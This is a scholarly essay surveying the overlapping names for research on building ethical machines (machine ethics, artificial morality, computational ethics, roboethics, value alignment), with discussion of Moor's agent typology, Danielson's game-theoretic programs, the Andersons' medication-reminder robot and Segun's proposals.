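# Names for research on ethical machines: machine ethics, artificial morality, computational ethics, roboethics and value alignment

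## One project, many names

Some researchers try to build machines whose choices take ethical considerations into account. Their examples range from driverless trains and care robots to software that decides whether to block a credit card. The researchers come from philosophy, computer science, robotics and, more recently, the laboratories that train large AI models. They publish under many names, mainly machine ethics, artificial morality, computational ethics, roboethics, friendly AI and value alignment. Some authors use several of these as synonyms in a single sentence. Others insist that the names mark separate fields, and a newcomer often cannot tell which usage an author follows.

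Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen wrote one of the first books on the subject without settling on a name for it. In *Moral machines*, Wallach and Allen (2009) offered four: machine morality, machine ethics, roboethics and artificial morality. Wallach repeated those four and added friendly AI in *The Conscience Of The Machine*, an editorial for the magazine *Philosophy Now* the same year. In a December 2008 talk, which he later adapted for print (Wallach, 2010), he listed six names, including artificial ethics and computational ethics but not artificial morality. The three lists contain seven names from about two years, and only machine ethics, machine morality and roboethics appear on all three. Value alignment appears on none of them because AI researchers took it up later.

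James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, wrote in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) that he was "not committed to any particular term". He chose "robot ethics" because it suggests artificial agency, and he stretched "robot" to cover software as well as hardware. *Philosophy Now* ran the article under the heading "Machine Morality". The article sorts ethical agents into four kinds, a scheme Moor had already published twice. His 2006 paper on the four kinds has "machine ethics" in its title. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) cites that paper and mentions "machine ethics" and "computational ethics" as other names for the subject. The same scheme therefore appeared under three labels between 2006 and 2009, with no changes to match them.

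Researchers have used several names for this work since at least the field's early meetings. The contents page for a symposium on machine ethics run by AAAI, the main American association for AI research, lists nineteen papers besides the preface (AAAI, 2005). Six have "machine ethics" in the title, and others have "machine morality", "ethical robots" or "moral intelligence".

Researchers kept coining names even after there were plenty to choose from. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, collected eleven, including "cyborg ethics" and "ethicALife", and then proposed a new field, "AI safety engineering". *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) acknowledges that its subject is usually called machine ethics but uses "ethical machine reasoning" to stress that the paper deals with computation.

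### How machines should choose, and how people should treat them

The variety of names is more than a nuisance because people use them for two different questions: how a machine should choose, and how people should build, use and treat machines.

*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) opens with a case that shows the difference. A runaway train will kill five workers on its present track, or one worker if it switches to another. Which way the control software should steer is a question about the machine's choice. No steering rule settles whether a city should run driverless trains at all, or who answers for the deaths, because those are questions about human conduct. The London Underground first tested driverless trains in 1964, according to the same article. Rail workers feared for their jobs and passengers doubted the safety claims, so London Transport kept human drivers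 in charge of taking trains through the stations. That dispute was wholly about human conduct, because the trains made no ethical choices. The article still describes the driverless trains of 2006 as ethically oblivious.

Someone has to judge whether a machine is competent to make a decision and, separately, whether to let it. Moor imagines a robot that is perfectly competent to decide what a woman should have for her next meal. She would probably still want to decide for herself, and she would be right to. In another of his examples, the human relief effort in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina went so badly that a robot might have distributed aid more fairly, which would have been a reason to let it decide.

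In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2021) distinguishes between AI systems as objects, meaning tools that people make and use, and AI systems as subjects, meaning things that ethics might apply to in their own right. Of the chapter's nine sections on the main debates, only the last two, on machine ethics and artificial moral agents, treat AI systems as subjects. The others, which cover topics such as privacy, manipulation, opacity and bias, treat them as objects. Müller adds that it is often unclear whether "machine ethics" is supposed to cover all of AI ethics or only a part of it.

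The singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and humans may lose control of it, fits the division badly. Müller's chapter places it with the objects, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the longer entry on which Müller based the chapter, places it after both groups. The topic is hard to place because anyone worried about such a system wants to protect people from it, which is a matter of human conduct, and hopes to do so by giving it the right goals, which is a matter of how the machine chooses. Friendly AI and value alignment both grew out of that worry, which is part of why they fit poorly on lists of synonyms.

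The long lists of names mostly don't separate the two questions. Yampolskiy and Fox present their eleven names as variants of one effort to apply ethics to machines with some autonomy. The eleven include "robot rights", which concerns what people owe to machines, and "computer ethics", which has traditionally concerned what people do with computers. Even a machine that always chose well could leave every question in those two fields open.

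### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor's scheme helps with a different confusion, about what an "ethical machine" is supposed to be. Its four kinds are these:

- An *ethical-impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is the robotic camel jockey used in Qatar, which reduces the demand for children to ride in races. The robot has no ethics of any sort in its program.
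- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine pays out the correct sum, checks that the account holds the money and often caps the daily withdrawal. Its designers did the ethical thinking, and the machine carries out the result.
- An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information across many situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor had to go to fiction for his example: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws about protecting humans, obeying them and preserving themselves before they act.
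- A *full ethical agent* also makes ethical judgements and can often justify them, but has in addition the features that philosophers usually demand of a moral agent, namely consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts that are about things) and free will. A normal adult human is the standard case.

Most of the research under these names, or at least most of the research on how machines should choose, tries to build explicit agents. Moor recommends exactly that target. He thinks that aiming at full agents is aiming too high for now, and that stopping at implicit agents is settling for too little. Wallach gives the practical reason. As long as designers can predict every situation that a machine will meet, they can build the right responses in, and he calls the result operational morality. Once they cannot, the machine has to weigh moral considerations for itself, which he calls functional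 morality. (This is very nearly Moor's line between implicit and explicit agents, with new names for both sides of it.)

Moor answers the objection that a machine without consciousness cannot do ethics by comparing ethics to chess. A chess program is not conscious, but it plays well because it gets adequate information about the game and processes it properly. He sees no reason why ethical decisions must be different. The argument seems good enough for his purpose, which is only to show that explicit agents are worth trying to build. It does not show that such a machine would deserve blame for choosing badly, and Moor does not claim that it would; he suggests repairing it. He takes more seriously the objection that ethics depends heavily on common-sense knowledge, which the computers of his day mostly lacked.

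The border between implicit and explicit agents is less firm than it looks in the list. Moor conceded in 2007 that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree, and described an explicit agent as one that has general principles "or at least act[s] as if it had" them. His 2009 summary omits that last qualification, which matters because in both versions he allows that a machine might acquire its ethics by training a neural network, with no principle written down anywhere. Under Moor's definitions, an observer who sees such a network handle new cases sensibly could call it either explicit, because of its behaviour, or implicit, because its makers trained the good behaviour into it.

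Researchers nevertheless continue to use the scheme. *Machine Ethics*, the editorial of a 2019 special issue of the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, sorts the issue's papers into those on implicit agents and those on explicit agents, so some editors do count work on implicit agents as machine ethics. Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether the four categories are still valid given the European Union's AI Act, and calls them a typology of "machine morality".

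### Three theories to build in

Anyone who wants a machine to reason about right and wrong needs some account of what makes an act right, and most of the candidates come from three families of ethical theory. Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, measures consequences by the total good of everyone affected. Deontology holds that an act is right when it respects certain duties or rules, even if breaking them would produce a better result. Virtue ethics starts with character and holds that the right act is what a person with virtues such as honesty and courage would do in the circumstances.

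Wallach compares two versions of the runaway train case in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*. In one, throwing a switch saves five people but kills another. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the train's path. A utilitarian program that counted only lives would treat the cases alike, but a deontological program with a rule against using a person merely as a means would refuse to push. Wallach reports that most people would throw the switch and only a small percentage would push the man. A designer who wants the machine to match ordinary moral judgement therefore cannot rely on counting lives.

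The theories also require different things of an engineer. Wallach points out that a computer would need extensive knowledge of the world, of human psychology and of the effects of its own actions to calculate the net benefit of each option. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) argues that under virtue ethics, designers should ask how to build a machine whose constitution leads it to act appropriately in any situation, rather than look for an algorithm that picks the right action. The meaning of "consistent" also varies by theory. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), on the moral self-consistency of language models, associates consistency with impartial and universal principles in deontology, a stable ordering of preferences in consequentialism, and integrity of character in virtue ethics.

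Yampolskiy and Fox complain that the great majority of papers do little more than argue over which school of ethics to install in machines. This debate occurs under the different labels. The AAAI programme of 2005 includes a paper titled "Deontological Machine Ethics" and another on a "Utilibot", a mobile robot designed on utilitarian lines. A reader therefore can't tell from the label "machine ethics" which ethical theory a paper supports.

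### Synonymy, polysemy and first uses

Research on ethical machines goes by several names, an example of what linguists call synonymy. Allen and colleagues, for instance, introduce machine ethics as "also known as machine morality, artificial morality, or computational ethics". A reader who did not know this might assume that the four are separate fields because their names differ. Psychologists, who have the same problem with names for mental traits, call this error the jangle fallacy.

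Polysemy is when one name has several meanings, and "robot ethics" is probably the worst example among these names. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who found three meanings: the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. Two papers on robot ethics may therefore have nothing in common except that both concern robots. Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that two things are the same because they share a name.

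Roboethics has been used in two senses. Wallach's lists include it among the names for building machines that make moral decisions. The roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio, who organised the first symposium on roboethics, used it for the ethics behind the design, development and employment of intelligent machines. A reader who knows only one of these senses will misread texts that use the other.

The dates in a paper's citations are a poor guide to when a label was first used. Waldrop (1987), in *A Question of Responsibility* in *AI Magazine*, called for a theory and practice of machine ethics, but the earliest work that Yampolskiy and Fox, who were not writing a history, cite for that name is from 2006. For friendly AI they cite a 2008 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had begun using the term some seven years earlier. In the table, "by" before a year means that the label was already in use then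 and may well be older.

| Label | Approximate first use | Discipline it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | 1987; as the name of a research field, 2004 | Artificial intelligence, soon joined by philosophy |
| Artificial morality | 1992 | Philosophy, drawing on game theory |
| Friendly AI | About 2001 | Research on future AI, largely outside universities |
| Roboethics | By 2004 | Robotics |
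| Machine morality | By 2005 | Philosophy and artificial intelligence |
| Computational ethics | By 2006 | Computer and information ethics |
| Value alignment | About 2014 | Artificial intelligence, especially work on long-term safety |

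## Machine ethics and artificial morality

Machine ethics and artificial morality are the two oldest labels in the table. "Machine ethics" comes from a magazine article about the values built into computers, and "artificial morality" comes from a book on game theory, but by 2006 the same people were using both terms.

### How machine ethics got its name

Waldrop began his 1987 article with Asimov's three laws, but his case for machine ethics doesn't depend on science-fiction robots. He thought that intelligent machines would embody values and assumptions whether or not their programmers meant them to, so people should consider which values those were. The AI researcher Jaime Carbonell had shown how a hierarchy of goals could guide a program's reasoning, and Waldrop suggested that a machine might act on ethical values if such a hierarchy included ethical goals.

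Few people seem to have noticed Waldrop's use of the term "machine ethics". Wikipedia's article *Machine Ethics* describes it as apparently the first. But a timeline in the *Scientific American* article *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) credits J. Storrs Hall, a writer on future technology, with introducing the term in 2000. Hall may well have come up with the phrase independently.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, probably did the most to establish "machine ethics" as the name of a field. Some of the people involved had been meeting since 2002 at a workshop in Baden-Baden called "Cognitive, Emotive and Ethical Aspects of Decision Making in Humans and in Artificial Intelligence", a title that contains none of the names covered in this report. In 2004 the Andersons published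 "Toward Machine Ethics", which proposed programming ethical principles into robots. They helped organise the AAAI symposium in 2005 and edited a special issue of a computing journal in 2006.

The introduction to the 2011 anthology *Machine Ethics* defines the field as developing ethics for machines, not for the people who use them. The distinction depends on the machine's autonomy. Someone who steers an ordinary vacuum cleaner is responsible for where it goes, but a robotic one finds its own way, and nobody can supervise its every move without losing the benefit of having it.

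### Danielson's games

Peter Danielson, a Canadian philosopher, published *Artificial Morality: Virtuous Robots for Virtual Games* in 1992. In it he took up an old question in moral philosophy, whether a purely self-interested agent has any reason to be moral. David Gauthier had argued in the 1980s that it does, roughly because others will make deals with an agent they can recognise as cooperative that they would not make with a known cheat. Danielson turned the argument into computer programs and had them play against each other. The robots of the title are strategies in these games, not physical machines.

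The basic game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, once and without an agreement that anyone could enforce, whether to cooperate or to defect. With the usual textbook numbers, the payoffs look like this (the first number in each cell goes to the player on the left):

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

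Defecting earns more whatever the other player does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, but they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

Danielson let the programs find out how their opponents decide before they moved. A conditional cooperator uses this information to cooperate only with programs that will cooperate with it. When it meets an unconditional defector, it finds that cooperating would earn it nothing, so it defects and both get 1. When it meets another conditional cooperator, both cooperate and both get 3. (Getting this to run takes some care. If each program waits to learn what the other will do, neither ever moves. A programmer has to break the circle, for instance by having the program cooperate with any exact copy of itself.)

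So a conditional cooperator never scores lower than a defector it plays against, and it gets 2 points more than mutual defection would give when it plays another conditional cooperator. That doesn't quite show that morality is advantageous, because the result also depends on the other programs in the population. Suppose ten programs each play the other nine once, and some are unconditional cooperators, which always cooperate. In the first population below, a conditional cooperator gets 9 points from the three others of its kind, 6 from the two unconditional cooperators and 4 from the four defectors, for a total of 19.

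| Population | Each conditional or reciprocal cooperator | Each defector | Each unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 conditional, 2 unconditional, 4 defectors | 19 | 17 | 15 |
| 2 conditional, 4 unconditional, 4 defectors | 19 | 25 | 15 |
| 4 reciprocal, 2 unconditional, 4 defectors | 23 | 17 | 3 |

The defectors win in the second population because it gives them more unconditional cooperators as victims. Conditional cooperators also cooperate with these victims, and so leave them for the defectors to exploit. The third row replaces the conditional cooperators with reciprocal cooperators, the type Danielson came to favour, which cooperate only when the other program's cooperation depends on their own. They defect against unconditional cooperators, which will cooperate anyway, and get 5 points from each.

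Reciprocal cooperators earn the most, but they also cheat the innocent, which makes them an odd model of virtue. The games support only the claim that a self-interested agent has reason to accept some moral constraints, which is much less than most people mean by morality. Artificial morality originally meant using programs to do moral philosophy, whether or not anyone would ever install them in a useful machine.

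Allen and colleagues gave the label a more practical meaning. They cite Danielson's games as the start of attempts to implement ethical capacities in AI, but they describe artificial morality as the engineering problem of getting artificial agents to act "as if they were moral agents". Their examples are machines that people might meet, such as hospital couriers and credit card systems. The same three authors used "Artificial Morality" in the title of a 2005 paper and "Machine Ethics" in the title of another in 2006.

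### The Andersons' reminder robot

The Andersons' best-known machine reminds patients to take their medicine. In the introduction to *Machine Ethics*, they explain their choice of such ordinary machines using a demonstration video of a different reminder robot. That robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, tells her to show it the empty pillbox and then lectures her. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video suggests that the woman knows. Later she has company and sends the robot away, and it replies, "You don't love me anymore." The robot's makers had made choices about her autonomy, privacy and feelings, though they presumably thought they were just building a mobile alarm clock.

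The Andersons' robot is a Nao, a humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. It can walk to a patient, bring medicine, talk, and email an overseer, who would normally be a doctor. The ethical problem is deciding when to remind a patient who hasn't taken a drug, and when to report a patient who refuses.

The starting point is a set of prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for obligations that normally bind us but can give way to a stronger obligation, as when someone breaks a trivial promise to prevent serious harm. The robot has three: to make sure the patient gets the benefit of the drug, to prevent the harm of not taking it, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Reminding the patient too often or reporting too soon violates the third duty.

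The Andersons' published method scores each possible action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Ross never said how to weigh one duty against another, and adding up the scores would assume that a point of harm counts as much as a point of autonomy. The Andersons wanted to work out how to weigh the duties from cases on which ethicists already agree.

They took those cases from a related dilemma. A patient refuses a treatment, and a health-care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. With three duties and two actions, only 18 cases were possible. The Andersons gave a learning program four of these cases with the correct answers, and the same four with the actions swapped as examples of wrong answers. The program used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces readable rules. It began with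 the rule that every action is preferable to every other, then added and refined conditions until the rule accepted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The finished rule also gave the correct answer in the other 14 cases.

Under Anderson and Anderson's version of the rule for the robot, it must challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. Any failure to prevent harm is therefore enough to require a challenge, but a loss of benefit must be large. This matches Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help.

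The learning ends before the robot starts work. For each drug, the overseer enters the time it is due, the most harm that missing it could cause, the most good that taking it could do, and how long it would take for the full harm to occur and for the good to be fully lost. The robot uses these to update the scores as time passes. It then subtracts the scores of one action from those of the other and checks whether the differences are big enough to satisfy the rule.

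In a simplified example with invented numbers, a patient refuses a drug at noon, and the robot can either accept the refusal or notify the doctor. The robot checks every two hours, and the rule requires it to notify the doctor once the difference on harm reaches 1 or the difference on benefit reaches 3. Accepting scores +1 on autonomy and notifying scores −1, so the difference on autonomy is always −2. All the harm or loss of benefit has happened by 4 p.m. Scores are in the order harm, benefit, autonomy.

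| Drug and time | Accept refusal | Notify doctor | Difference | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any drug, noon | 0, 0, +1 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, −2 | Accept |
| Missing it does considerable harm, 2 p.m. | −1, 0, +1 | +1, 0, −1 | +2, 0, −2 | Notify |
| Taking it does considerable good, 2 p.m. | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | 0, +2, −2 | Accept |
| Taking it does considerable good, 4 p.m. | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | 0, +4, −2 | Notify |
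| Taking it does some good, 4 p.m. | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | 0, +2, −2 | Accept |

The robot reports the dangerous refusal at two o'clock and the merely wasteful one at four. It never reports a patient for refusing a drug of modest benefit. If someone asks why, the rule provides a reason that a person can understand and dispute, which the Andersons consider essential.

There were only four training cases and 14 test cases, and the right answers all came from one book on medical decision-making, whose verdicts the Andersons assumed bioethicists would share. The test therefore shows that the rule generalises within a tiny grid of cases, but it provides little evidence that the rule is right. People also make much of the ethical judgement before the rule is applied, when they decide that a harm is "considerable" and that these three duties are the ones that matter.

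In 2007, the Andersons stated the rule for health-care workers and applied it only when the patient's decision was not fully autonomous. Under that version, an informed adult who refuses for considered reasons is not challenged. The 2010 wording omits this condition, so the robot reports the same adult to the doctor as soon as harm threatens, even though the Andersons assume that the robot's patients are competent adults. The 2010 wording may just be a simplification for a popular magazine, but if the robot really runs on it, the omission changes the robot's ethics considerably.

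The Andersons describe Nao as, to their knowledge, the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions. They also describe plans for a fuller version, called EthEl, that would recharge itself, run errands and fetch a nurse for a resident in distress, acting at each moment on its most pressing duty. They say this version would need a more complicated principle.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

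In a 2005 paper, Allen, Smit and Wallach sorted the ways of building ethical machines into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. Researchers kept using these terms, whether they called their work machine ethics or artificial morality.

A top-down designer starts from an ethical theory and writes a program that uses it to rank the options. The simplest example is a utilitarian calculator. For each person an action affects, it multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure by its duration and probability, then adds up the results. An action that gives one person a guaranteed pleasure of intensity 2 for one day, and another a 50% chance of a displeasure of intensity 1 for three days, scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The program picks the action with the highest score. Other top-down designers use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to try to prove that a robot will take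 only permissible actions.

Allen and colleagues see two problems with this approach. Philosophers' principles often require incompatible actions or give no guidance. And an action has effectively limitless consequences, so a program that tried to weigh them all would never finish. These problems seem serious for a general-purpose moral machine but much less so for a narrow one. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, for instance, programmed the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects but forbids the same harms as means to an end. Their program therefore treats the switch and bridge versions of the runaway train case differently, as most people do. Danielson cited the program as evidence that Wallach and Allen had given up on top-down design too early.

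In a bottom-up design, the machine develops its behaviour through examples, trial and error or simulated evolution, without starting from a theory. Anderson and Anderson describe two such projects. In 2005, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed searching the web for what people have considered acceptable and using statistics to decide new cases. In 2006, Marcello Guarini suggested that a neural network could learn from existing cases to recognise acceptable decisions in similar ones.

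The obvious worry about the first project is that the majority can be wrong, and about the second that the network's answers come without reasons. Allen and colleagues think the most feasible approach may be to imitate how children develop a sense of morality, though they add that this process is not very reliable in children.

In a hybrid approach, the designer fixes some values in advance and the system learns how to apply them. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn has designed such a system for elder care. Its basic values come from Martha Nussbaum's account of the capabilities that a decent life requires, and it also allows for what matters to the individual patient.

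Misselhorn classifies the Andersons' method as top-down and argues that care work needs something more flexible. "Top-down" fits how the robot runs, since on the ward it applies a fixed principle to a fixed list of duties. But its makers used a program to extract that principle from cases, which is a bottom-up step, so "hybrid" seems to me at least as good a description.

### Misselhorn's division of labour

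Misselhorn has also proposed a distinction between the two terms. She uses "artificial morality" for the part of AI that explores whether and how to give artificial systems moral capacities, with the goal of building artificial moral agents. Machine ethics, in her usage, is the philosophical discipline that examines the issues this raises. Some of these issues are conceptual, such as what moral agency is and whether a machine can have it. The normative issues are, narrowly, which moral standards to build in and, more broadly, whether anyone should build such machines at all and which decisions people should never delegate to them.

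Under this proposal, machine ethics might examine the building of moral machines, just as medical ethics examines medicine. Samuel Segun, an advocate of computational ethics, likewise describes machine ethics as mainly theoretical.

However, the proposal does not match how people have named their work in the most prominent case, that of the Andersons. They wrote a learning program, put its output into a walking robot, and called all of this machine ethics. They use a different name, "machine metaethics", for much of what Misselhorn means by machine ethics. Susan Leigh Anderson's essay "Machine Metaethics", in *Machine Ethics*, discusses the goal of the field, whether ethics is computable and which theory to implement.

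| | Building machines with moral capacities | Philosophical questions about them |
|---|---|---|
| Misselhorn | Artificial morality | Machine ethics |
| The Andersons | Machine ethics | Machine metaethics |
| Allen and colleagues | Machine ethics, also called artificial morality | Also part of machine ethics |

Misselhorn's definitions do not match how some other researchers use the terms. Misselhorn defines machine ethics as philosophy about robots, but the Andersons' papers on machine ethics present a robot. Danielson's book uses the label "artificial morality", which Misselhorn reserves for AI, although its question belongs to moral philosophy. Allen and colleagues also depart from Misselhorn's definitions, because they describe machine ethics as fundamentally concerned with advancing the relevant technologies.

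Misselhorn's distinction is still a reasonable recommendation for future use, because building a moral machine and asking whether to build it are different activities, and it helps a field to have a word for each. The distinction works well for sorting questions but much less well for sorting papers or people, since single projects, and often single papers, contain both activities. When the Andersons argue that several duties capture ethics better than one supreme principle, they are doing machine ethics in Misselhorn's sense. A few pages later, when they describe the learning program, they are doing artificial morality.

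Researchers working under the label "machine ethics" also disagree about what to build. Some contributors to the Andersons' anthology don't want machines to make ethical decisions at all. Susan Leigh Anderson recommends starting with programs that only advise people, partly because such programs raise no question about their own moral standing. The Andersons' first system, MedEthEx, was an adviser. It used the learned rule to tell a health-care worker how to respond to a refusal and gave a justification, but the worker could ignore both.

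### Müller's objection and the functional reading

Müller doubts that there is a consistent notion of machine ethics. On weak versions, a machine "has an ethics" in a sense that nobody would normally accept as sufficient, for example without reflection or even action. On strong versions, the machine is a moral agent with its own responsibilities, and there may currently be no such machines. Müller therefore does not discuss machine ethics at length and turns to moral agency.

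He also suspects that some of the work rests on a bad inference, that because machines act in ethically relevant ways, we need a machine ethics. I think he is right that the inference is bad, and Danielson gives a good counterexample. A lift is a driverless train on a vertical track, but it never has to choose between killing one person and killing five, because its shaft keeps people out of the way. Good design removed the dilemma without giving the lift any ethics. The Andersons could reply, much as Wallach does, that a robot among elderly residents will meet situations that nobody foresaw. That seems correct, but it means the need for machine ethics depends on the machine and its surroundings.

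The best answer to the main objection is to define "ethics" functionally, by what a system does and not what it is made of, just as a clock is anything that keeps time. Allen and colleagues set aside whether a machine can be genuinely ethical or autonomous and ask only that its behaviour satisfy appropriate norms. They argue that to minimise harm, a system must at least register the possible harmful consequences of its options and choose its actions accordingly. They disagree among themselves about whether a computer could have a mind, but their approach doesn't depend on the answer. The Andersons similarly separate doing the right thing from being responsible for it. They grant that responsibility requires intentions and free will, but a machine can act correctly and cite an acceptable principle without either.

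This middle ground is Wallach's functional morality. He and Allen place machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations. A hammer is low on both. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy but little ethical sensitivity, while MedEthEx has a lot of sensitivity but hardly any autonomy. On this view, the weak and strong versions that Müller describes are two ends of a range, with many real machines in between.

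Misselhorn narrows the middle ground by requiring a machine to have internal states that play the roles of belief and desire. In a standard philosophical account, people act for a reason when a belief and a desire (or some similar attitude) together explain the act. The reminder robot arguably meets this condition. One of its states tracks how much harm the missed dose will do, as a belief would, and its rule favours actions that prevent such harm, as a desire would. An ordinary cash machine has nothing that represents the customer's interests, even though its designers considered them. With this condition, the functional reading excludes the cash machine but still applies to something that exists.

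Müller could reply that this is simply one of the weak versions. The robot can't reflect on its rule, so it couldn't notice that the 2010 wording overrides an informed refusal, let alone object. Guarini, who built neural networks for moral judgement, argued that an agent must be able to question and revise its first instructions, because otherwise its designer would have to be perfect. If having an ethics requires that ability, the robot doesn't have one. I think this reply is a good objection to the word "ethics" but a weak one to the research, since a robot that reports dangerous refusals and leaves harmless ones alone is better than the one that lectures.

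Anyone who relies on the functional reading should say which functions count. Allen and colleagues discuss a moral version of the Turing test, in which a judge reads pairs of descriptions, one of a human's action and one of a machine's, and the machine fails if the judge can pick it out more often than chance. The test covers only behaviour, and they concede that the ordinary human standard may be too low. The Andersons would compare the machine's actions and reasons with those of a trained ethicist. A neural network that behaved well but could not explain its actions might pass the first test but would fail the second.

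## Computational ethics

Authors use "computational ethics" in at least three ways. Many treat it as another name for machine ethics. Segun proposes keeping it for a narrower field, which turns ethical principles into working programs. In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues use it more broadly, for the formal modelling of moral judgement in both people and machines.

"Computational ethics" is least confusing when it is a synonym for "machine ethics". Allen and colleagues used it this way in 2006, and the usage is still current. *Machine Ethics: Do Androids Dream of Being Good People?* (2023) begins with the words "Machine ethics, or computational ethics", and *Limitations of Computational Morality* (Richter, 2026) also treats the two names as synonyms.

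Computational ethics differs from computer ethics, which concerns the conduct of people who make and use computers. The usual topics of computer ethics include privacy, property rights and accountability. Suppose a hospital buys a program that ranks patients for intensive care. How the program should rank them is a question of computational ethics. Whether the hospital may sell patients' records to pay for the program, and whether an engineer who finds a fault must report it, are questions of computer ethics.

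Some work falls between computer ethics and computational ethics. Jeroen van den Hoven and Gert-Jan Lokhorst's 2002 paper "Deontic logic and computer-supported computer ethics" has "computer ethics" in its title, but it combines logics of obligation, knowledge and action into one formal model. Awad and colleagues cite it as an example of putting ethics into algorithmic form.

### Segun's narrower field

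Segun thinks "machine ethics" is too broad a name for the project of embedding ethics in AI systems. He counts four themes in work under that name: how to program AI systems to be ethical, how such systems make moral decisions, whether a machine could be a moral agent, and whether it could be conscious. He also finds much of this work theoretical, and wants a separate name for the people who write and test the programs.

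One of his examples is the principle that right acts are those that cause the least harm. A philosopher can defend it, but a computer can't follow it until someone specifies what "least harm" means. To use invented numbers, suppose a robot must either cause four people a harm of 3 each or cause one person a harm of 10. A program that adds up harms will harm the one person, because 10 is less than 12. A program that minimises the worst harm to any individual will harm the four, because 3 is less than 10. If the larger harm has only a 50% chance of happening, the programmer also has to decide whether to count it as 5 or as 10. These are ethical choices, and someone who only discussed the principle could easily overlook them.

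Segun draws robot ethics, machine ethics and computational ethics as three overlapping circles and assigns a subject to six of the regions:

| Region | Subject |
|---|---|
| Robot ethics only | Whether the design and purpose of intelligent systems are ethical |
| Machine ethics only | Which ethical principles suit AI systems |
| Computational ethics only | Programming and developing robots to be ethical |
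| Robot ethics and machine ethics | Relations between humans and machines |
| Machine ethics and computational ethics | Rationality and consciousness in computers |
| All three | Moral agency |

These research communities approach even shared subjects differently. On moral agency, for example, robot ethicists ask whether robots have rights, machine ethicists ask what would qualify something as a moral agent, and computational ethicists try to build a moral agent.

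The diagram doesn't fit Segun's own description of machine ethics very well. It places programming in the computational circle alone, but programming systems to be ethical is the first item on his list of machine-ethics themes. He defines programming there as embedding an ethical principle or a moral code in the system, which is the same project he says machine ethics is the wrong name for.

Segun could reply, as some of his remarks suggest, that machine ethicists only work out how someone might program an ethical system, and computational ethicists then do it. But his main evidence that computational ethicists have built such systems is a 2007 paper by the Andersons titled "Machine Ethics: Creating an Ethical Intelligent Agent". He had already quoted it in his account of machine ethics, to define an explicit ethical agent. The Andersons don't seem to recognise the boundary either. Both co-authored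 the 2022 paper on computational ethics, and *Machine Ethics*, a project website that lists them among its people, includes that paper in the same list of projects as MedEthEx.

Segun anticipates a related objection, that computational ethics is just what computer scientists and robot ethicists already do. He answers that it requires knowledge of ethics that perhaps only a moral philosopher has. That may be true, but a computer scientist and a moral philosopher had been combining the two fields since 2004 under the older name, machine ethics.

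Defending a moral principle and getting a computer to follow it are different tasks that require different skills, and programming a principle exposes gaps that arguing for it can hide. A reader can also check fairly easily whether a paper contains a program and tests of it. The names for the two tasks are much less settled. Misselhorn, like Segun, uses "machine ethics" for the theoretical work, but she calls the building of moral machines "artificial morality". Segun also quotes with approval Ruvinsky's 2007 definition of computational ethics as simulating societies of agents that follow various ethical principles and observing what happens. Danielson had done something very similar in 1992 and called it artificial morality.

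### How long an ethical decision takes

Segun's emphasis on computing also raises the question of whether a machine could follow a given ethical theory with a realistic amount of time and memory. Philosophers can usually ignore this question. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if it can be solved within such limits. In a workshop paper, Stenseke and a co-author (2022) pointed out that the choice of ethical theory affects how long a decision takes, which matters a great deal when a self-driving car is about to crash or a robot is operating on a patient.

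The trouble is that the number of possible plans multiplies with each step. If a machine has ten options at each step, it has 100 possible plans of two steps, 1,000 of three and ten billion of ten. A computer that could evaluate a million plans a second would need about two hours and 47 minutes to check all the ten-step plans, and almost 32 years to check all the fifteen-step plans. Even a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only three more steps in the same time.

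Memory is less of a problem here because the program can examine the ten billion plans one at a time and keep only the best so far. Storing them all would take 100 gigabytes at one byte per step. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) concentrates on time because a program needs time to use memory, so a limit on time usually limits memory too.

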